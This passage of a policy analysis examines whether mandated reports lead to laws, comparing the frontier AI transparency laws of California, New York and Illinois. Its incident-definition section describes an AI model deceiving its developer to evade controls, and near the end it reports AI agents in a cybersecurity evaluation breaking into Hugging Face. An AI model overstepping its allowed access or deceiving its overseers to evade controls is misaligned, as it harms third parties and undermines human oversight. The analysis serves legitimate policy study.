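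| Colorado task force | About on time | No agreed text | Two legislators led the panel | Governor wanted changes | Industry and consumer groups wanted opposite changes | Act postponed |
| National Security Commission on AI | In installments over more than a year | Draft text attached | Members of Congress and their staff | Concern about China | Few companies stood to lose | Several proposals enacted |
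| California inventories | Second one over five months late | None required | Senator with three related bills | Press criticism of the first inventory | Unions opposed SB 1248 | No law by July 2026 |
| California frontier AI report | During the session | Findings echo the report | Senator with an existing bill | Dispute over the SB 1047 veto | Business groups | Law in about three months |

Whether a report arrives while legislators can still use it seems to matter more than whether it meets its statutory deadline. Colorado's task force finished almost exactly when the law required but achieved little. The national security commission took far longer than six months, but it sent Congress proposals in time for the defense bill.

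A report probably needed a sponsor to lead to a law, but having one clearly wasn't enough. Botzow in Vermont and Wiener in California got their laws. Cabaldon chaired a Senate committee and introduced three bills related to automated systems, but SB 1248 died and SB 719 became a law about cars. A statute that names the committees that receive a report can also leave out the legislators who care most about the subject. AB 302 doesn't name Cabaldon's committee, even though that committee handles privacy and technology in the Senate.

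In these cases, organized opposition was only loosely related to whether a proposal became law. SB 53 passed despite opposition from business groups, after its supporters had made many concessions. In Colorado, each side wanted a different change to an existing law, so no concession could satisfy both. Draft text helped the national security commission, but its proposals could also be added to a bill that reliably passes and had few obvious opponents, and we can't tell from this case how much each factor contributed.

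These six cases can't show how often reports lead to laws because they weren't chosen at random. Four of the six reports preceded a law that adopted at least some of their ideas, a much higher rate than the California auditor's one in four. But people write about task forces and commissions that produce laws or public arguments, not about routine reports such as the quarterly one on jet fuel. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 22% to 96%.

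The cases are most useful for disproving simple rules. The AB 302 inventories had two named committees, an annual deadline and unanimous support at the start, so those features don't guarantee a law, or even an accurate report. The governor's report had no statutory mandate, so a report doesn't need one to influence a law. A fairer test of how often reports succeed would trace what the legislature did with each of the 24 reports that the Department of Technology lists for 2024 and 2025, including the ones that never made the news.

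## What the frontier AI laws require, feature by feature

The frontier AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois together require six reports to legislatures. California's SB 53 requires four, due on January 1, 2027, although one depends on funding. New York and Illinois each require one, first due later.

These details come from the texts of the laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the California law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is the March 2026 amendment that replaced the RAISE Act's original text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the enacted version of SB 315.

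| Report | Author | Recipient | Content | First due | Frequency | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, definitions | Department of Technology | Legislature | Whether and how to update three definitions | January 1, 2027 | Annual | None |
| California, incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Anonymized summary of critical safety incidents | January 1, 2027 | Annual | None |
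| California, whistleblowers | Attorney General | Legislature and governor | Anonymized summary of employees' reports | January 1, 2027 | Annual | None |
| California, CalCompute | Government Operations Agency | Legislature | Plan for a public computing cluster | January 1, 2027, if funded | Once | Not applicable |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Governor and eight legislators | Incidents, other safety information and any recommended updates to the law | January 1, 2028 | Annual | None |
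| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | General Assembly and governor | Same as New York | January 1, 2029 | Annual | None |

### The definitions report

All three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model.

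The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argued in comments to the governor's experts that fixed numbers like these are especially likely to become obsolete. Hypothetically, if better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer could match a model at today's threshold after three years with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth as many. If that were its largest model, none of the three laws would apply to the developer.

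SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training a model.

These criteria probably favor new numbers over a new kind of definition. A definition based on a model's abilities might track danger more closely, but a developer can't be sure of those abilities before training the model. Computing power and revenue are easier to know in advance.

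The California Department of Technology has started work on the report. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on each definition through an online form, promised information sessions on how to use the form, and said the department would review only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026. That left seven months to write the report. The comments predate AI developments in the second half of the year, so the department will have to research those itself.

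### The other five reports

California's Office of Emergency Services will summarize the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The three states define these incidents the same way, and most of the definition requires actual harm. One category is tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) in a way that injures or kills someone. Another is loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

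The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no injury results. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The annual summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train frontier models, so the summary might cover only two or three incidents in little detail. Legislators could find it hard to tell whether the law needed changing.

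California exempts the original incident reports from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send individual reports to the legislature at any time, after considering the same kinds of risk. Illinois allows this too. New York's office may share incident reports with "other governmental entities," which the law does not define. A report about one recent incident would probably get more attention than an annual summary, for the reasons McCubbins and Schwartz gave.

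The California Attorney General's report will summarize what employees disclose about their companies. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but its law does not specifically require the annual report to cover their disclosures.

SB 53 requires a 14-member consortium of academics, union representatives, advocates and technical experts to write the CalCompute report, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster. The report must estimate the cluster's cost and recommend sources of funding. The consortium dissolves once the legislature receives the report, so its members would have no official role in promoting the plan. The section, including the report requirement, takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

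New York and Illinois each require a single report that covers both incidents and recommendations. The agency writing it can suggest updates to any part of the law, whereas California's Department of Technology has to address only three definitions. But the New York and Illinois laws ask for recommended updates "if any," so an agency can comply without saying whether the law needs to change. California's department has to take a position every year, even if it recommends leaving the definitions alone.

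The New York and Illinois reports can also include any information the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety, so those agencies can describe a worrying event that falls just short of a critical safety incident. California's incident report has no such category.

### Which features the laws have

This table shows which laws have the features that earlier sections discussed. Each "yes" gives the provision. The California sections are in the Business and Professions Code unless the table gives another code.

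| Feature | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed deadline | Yes: §§ 22757.13(g), 22757.14(a) and (d); Government Code § 11546.8(f) | Yes: § 1422(7)(a) | Yes: § 15(g)(1) |
| Named receiving committee | No | Yes, through its leaders: § 1422(7)(c) | No |
| Required hearing on the report | No | No | No |
| Draft bill with the report | No | No | No |
| Legislature's duty to respond | No | No | No |
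| Expiry date on the annual report | No | No | No |
| Expiry date on the law | No | No | No |
| Penalty for an agency that does not report | No | No | No |
| Power to update the law's requirements by regulation | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules: § 22757.13(h) | Yes, but not the definitions: §§ 1422(8) and 1429 | No general power; the agency can accept equivalent federal rules: § 17(a) |

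The deadline is the only feature that all three laws clearly share, but some word it less firmly. Illinois requires its report "by" January 1. New York requires an annual report "beginning" on that date, and California uses the same word for its incident and whistleblower reports. An agency could argue that "beginning" gives it the rest of the year to file. But the entry in California's official register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the incident report as due on January 1, 2027.

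None of the laws requires anything to happen if the legislature ignores a report. The New York and Illinois laws mention hearings, but only for developers facing a fine for failing to register or pay fees.

The California, New York and Illinois laws set penalties for companies whose required documents are late or missing, but none for agencies that never send their reports to the legislature. In California, a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document can owe up to $1 million per violation. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

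Although the table doesn't show it, New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their agencies should find it easier to pay someone to write the report. New York also assigns the report to an office whose task is to implement the RAISE Act. SB 53 imposes no such charge and divides its reports among agencies with many other duties. Staff shortages have delayed other California reports, so funding could affect whether a report arrives on time more than the exact wording of the deadline does.

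The Illinois agency also has the longest time to prepare. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish safety frameworks and commission audits start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The first report is due a year after that, so the agency can use two years of incident reports and perhaps the first audits, but any recommendations will come two years after California's first.

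Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days of receiving it. These documents could give legislators and journalists information about particular companies before the agency's anonymized report appears. However, the auditors check whether a developer has followed the law's requirements for its safety framework and don't have to say whether those requirements are adequate.

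### Whether California's four-year limit applies

Section 10231.5 of California's Government Code, which limits new report mandates to four years, is still in force. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code § 10231.5* reproduces it as part of the 2026 code and lists no amendment since 2010.

Other California statutes deal with the limit in two ways. A law that requires a state board to report every year from 2018 is expressly exempt because it opens with "Notwithstanding Section 10231.5" (FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*). A law on a criminal justice report instead follows the limit by repealing its own chapter on June 30, 2030 (FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*).

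SB 53 neither exempts its three annual reports from section 10231.5 nor gives any of them an end date. The law's text doesn't show whether the people who requested the wording asked for reports without an end date, as the section allows, or someone forgot the clause.

The omission probably has no effect on whether the reports are due. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1585* (2010) shows that section 10231.5 specifies what legislators should put in a bill but does not itself end a report. In the register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the end date of the definitions report as "N/A" and lists a due date every January until at least 2039.

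The standard clause would have ended the duty to submit the definitions report by January 2030. The Department of Technology's other annual report, the inventory of automated decision systems, ends in 2029. Leaving out the clause gives slow recommendations more time to become law, but legislators will never have to decide whether the definitions report is worth keeping.

Another four-year rule in AB 1585 requires the Legislative Counsel to remove "obsolete" reports from the register, meaning unfiled reports that were due four or more years after the agency submitted its first one. Read literally, the rule would remove the Department of Technology's missing reports from 2031 on if the department filed in 2027 and later stopped. The register already lists due dates well after 2031, so the state doesn't seem to apply the rule literally to future reports. The rule could still make a lapse harder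 to notice.

In August 2026 the register showed no filing for the definitions report or the incident report, but neither was due until January 2027.

### Who will receive the reports

New York is the only one of the three states that names recipients likely to know the subject. Its report goes to the chair and ranking member of the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology and of the Assembly Committee on Science and Technology. It also goes to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, for a total of eight legislators. The minority leader and ranking member in each chamber usually belong to the party out of power, so the report will reach some people with a political reason to publicize a problem.

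This still leaves the recipients to decide what to do next, and it doesn't guarantee that the report arrives. New York agencies had never completed or submitted 41% of the studies that the state Senate's investigations committee reviewed in 2021.

The register lists the recipient of California's definitions report only as "Legislature." SB 53 requires the agency to submit the report under section 9795 of the Government Code, so each member gets a one-page summary and must request the full report. That section also requires the Secretary of the Senate or Chief Clerk of the Assembly to record the report's receipt in that chamber's journal. According to the California Legislature, the agency must also post the report on its website. The New York and Illinois laws do not themselves require publication of their reports.

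A California committee may get the report even though the statute doesn't name one. The California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2025) shows that the chamber sent reports that arrived that December to committees. For example, one on tobacco licensing fees went to the Committee on Budget, and one on restoring Clear Lake went to the Committee on Natural Resources.

If the Assembly also sends the definitions report to a committee, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would be a natural choice, since it handled SB 53. This makes the lack of a named committee less serious than it looks in the table. But the log only shows where the Assembly sent each report, and a committee that receives a report this way has no duty to read it.

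### What New York's office can change by rule

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, while New York's office can make rules that developers must follow. This is the biggest difference in how the two laws can adapt, but it does not apply to their definitions.

Section 1429 of New York's law lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed." The office could use these rules to settle practical questions, such as what an incident report should look like. Under the same section, the office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The examples listed include information after a critical safety incident and a requirement that developers send their safety frameworks to the office.

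The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are in another section of the statute, and nothing in section 1429 lets the office replace them. A rule might clarify how to count the computing power used in training, but a court would probably strike down a rule that set a different threshold if it were challenged. The statute also sets the deadlines for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties. New York, like California, needs a new law to change any of these.

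If developers' first incident reports turn out too vague to be useful, New York's office could write a rule requiring a fuller account a month after each incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so California would need a new law to add a similar requirement. Neither state's agency could make a developer with less than $500 million in revenue publish a safety framework, even if that developer built one of the most capable models in the world.

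Even the office's power to add reporting requirements is not entirely clear. The law lets the office "consider" them, and a company could argue that this does not let the office impose them. The provision is in a section titled "Rulemaking authority," so the office has the better argument, but a dispute could delay its first rules.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, going further than New York's law does now. California dropped that power, and New York left it out. None of the three states can update its thresholds without passing a bill.

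The power to make rules may also affect what New York's annual reports recommend. The office does not need to ask the legislature to fix a weakness that it can fix itself. Its recommendations would mainly concern definitions, penalties and other matters that are harder to change, and fewer of them might become law. A low enactment rate in New York would therefore not necessarily mean that the law was becoming outdated.

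### How federal rules could change the state laws

All three laws can adapt to federal rules without a new state law. In California and New York, the agency may adopt a regulation recognizing a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet that part of the state law by following the federal standard. New York also requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal incident reports.

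Illinois recognizes a federal standard through a notice on the agency's website instead of a regulation, but the effect could be much larger because a developer that follows the standard counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, not only its rules on incidents. To qualify, the standard must also require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois. An Illinois agency with no general rulemaking power could let developers replace most of their state duties with federal ones, but only if a federal standard that strict existed.

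If Congress or a federal agency defined a frontier model, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allowed. The definition in SB 53 would stay the same until the legislature amended it.

### Do the reports make revision more likely or easier to postpone?

Some lawyers expect the annual review to keep California's law up to date. The National Law Review wrote in an early summary of SB 53 that the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates, "meaning the law's scope will likely evolve over time."

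There are good reasons to think the report will lead to changes in the law. Legislators usually have to notice that a number is out of date before they can fix it, and they will receive the report every January, early enough for a bill that year. A department under the governor will have proposed the change after consulting industry, which should make a veto less likely. The legislature also wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

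The same history also supports a more pessimistic view, that the report lets legislators put off a decision they could not agree on. The bill's supporters gave up the Attorney General's power to change the definitions without another vote, and in exchange got a report that gives them a yearly opportunity to ask for one. When someone complains that the definitions are out of date, legislators can now reply that the department is studying them.

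The definitions were also part of the compromise. To reduce opposition, supporters had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the computing threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the department recommends covering more companies, it will reopen a dispute that the bill's supporters settled by conceding. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill after most of these changes, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further amendments.

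Both views may be right, but about different kinds of recommendation. Raising the computing threshold would relieve some companies of duties, and developers would have little reason to object. Lowering the revenue threshold would impose the full set of duties on companies that don't have them now. The annual report seems likely to help with the first change but may do little for the second. Lowering the revenue threshold matters more if the danger comes from a company that the current definitions don't cover.

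The similarity of the three laws could also discourage changes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard because the companies they cover operate across the country. If California alone adopted new thresholds, a company could be a large developer in one state and not in another. Developers could use this to argue against any change, and legislators might prefer to wait for the other states. But if California changed its definitions, New York and Illinois could copy the new text.

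### What prompted the laws of 2026

The first reports required under these laws are due in 2027, so they can't have led to the two major state laws on frontier AI that passed in 2026, New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law and bargaining with governors did much more to shape both.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but argued in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She had already agreed with legislators on changes that brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One change replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

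California's annual report is supposed to encourage this type of change. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the first signature to December 19 and Hochul's signing of the amendment to March 27, 98 days later. No agency had to study the definition first. Legislators had a strong reason to accept the changes because Hochul could have vetoed the original bill, and California had already written most of the text.

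Several findings in New York's amendment repeat SB 53's almost word for word, including one on the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosures. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) credited the governor's expert report as a basis for SB 53, so the report influenced New York indirectly.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modeled on the California and New York laws, the Daily Herald reported. It requires an annual report containing four items nearly identical to New York's. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, was closer to California's law. It would have required the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions, and would have created a consortium to plan a computing cluster called ILCompute.

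Illinois legislators evidently had both models for a report available, and they enacted the one that covers the whole law but makes recommendations optional. They also required the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped to satisfy opponents. This suggests that a provision can fail in one state and later pass in another, even if no agency in either state recommended it.

The federal government also had some influence. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act just over a week after President Trump issued an executive order intended to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Opponents of state laws often argue that companies can't cope with different rules in different states. Matching California's law weakens that argument, which may have made it more attractive to New York,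 although Hochul gave a different reason for the changes in her memorandum.

At the signing, Governor Pritzker instead blamed federal inaction, arguing that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to. A governor has political reasons to say this, but it fits the sequence of events, since states might have had less reason to write their own laws if Congress had passed a strong one.

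Incidents are a less likely cause of these particular laws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. New York had finished its amendment in March. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so the break-in can't have influenced that vote.

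The break-in could still lead to later bills, including bills to amend SB 53. California legislators considering such a bill before the session ended in August would not have had the definitions report, which was not yet in the register. Legislators working on a bill in 2027 could use both that report and the first summary of incidents.

However, that summary may not mention the break-in. If the break-in killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether it met that test is debatable. If it did, California's legislature would receive an anonymized entry about an event that METR had already described in public by name. Otherwise, legislators who relied only on the state's report would not learn about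 it.
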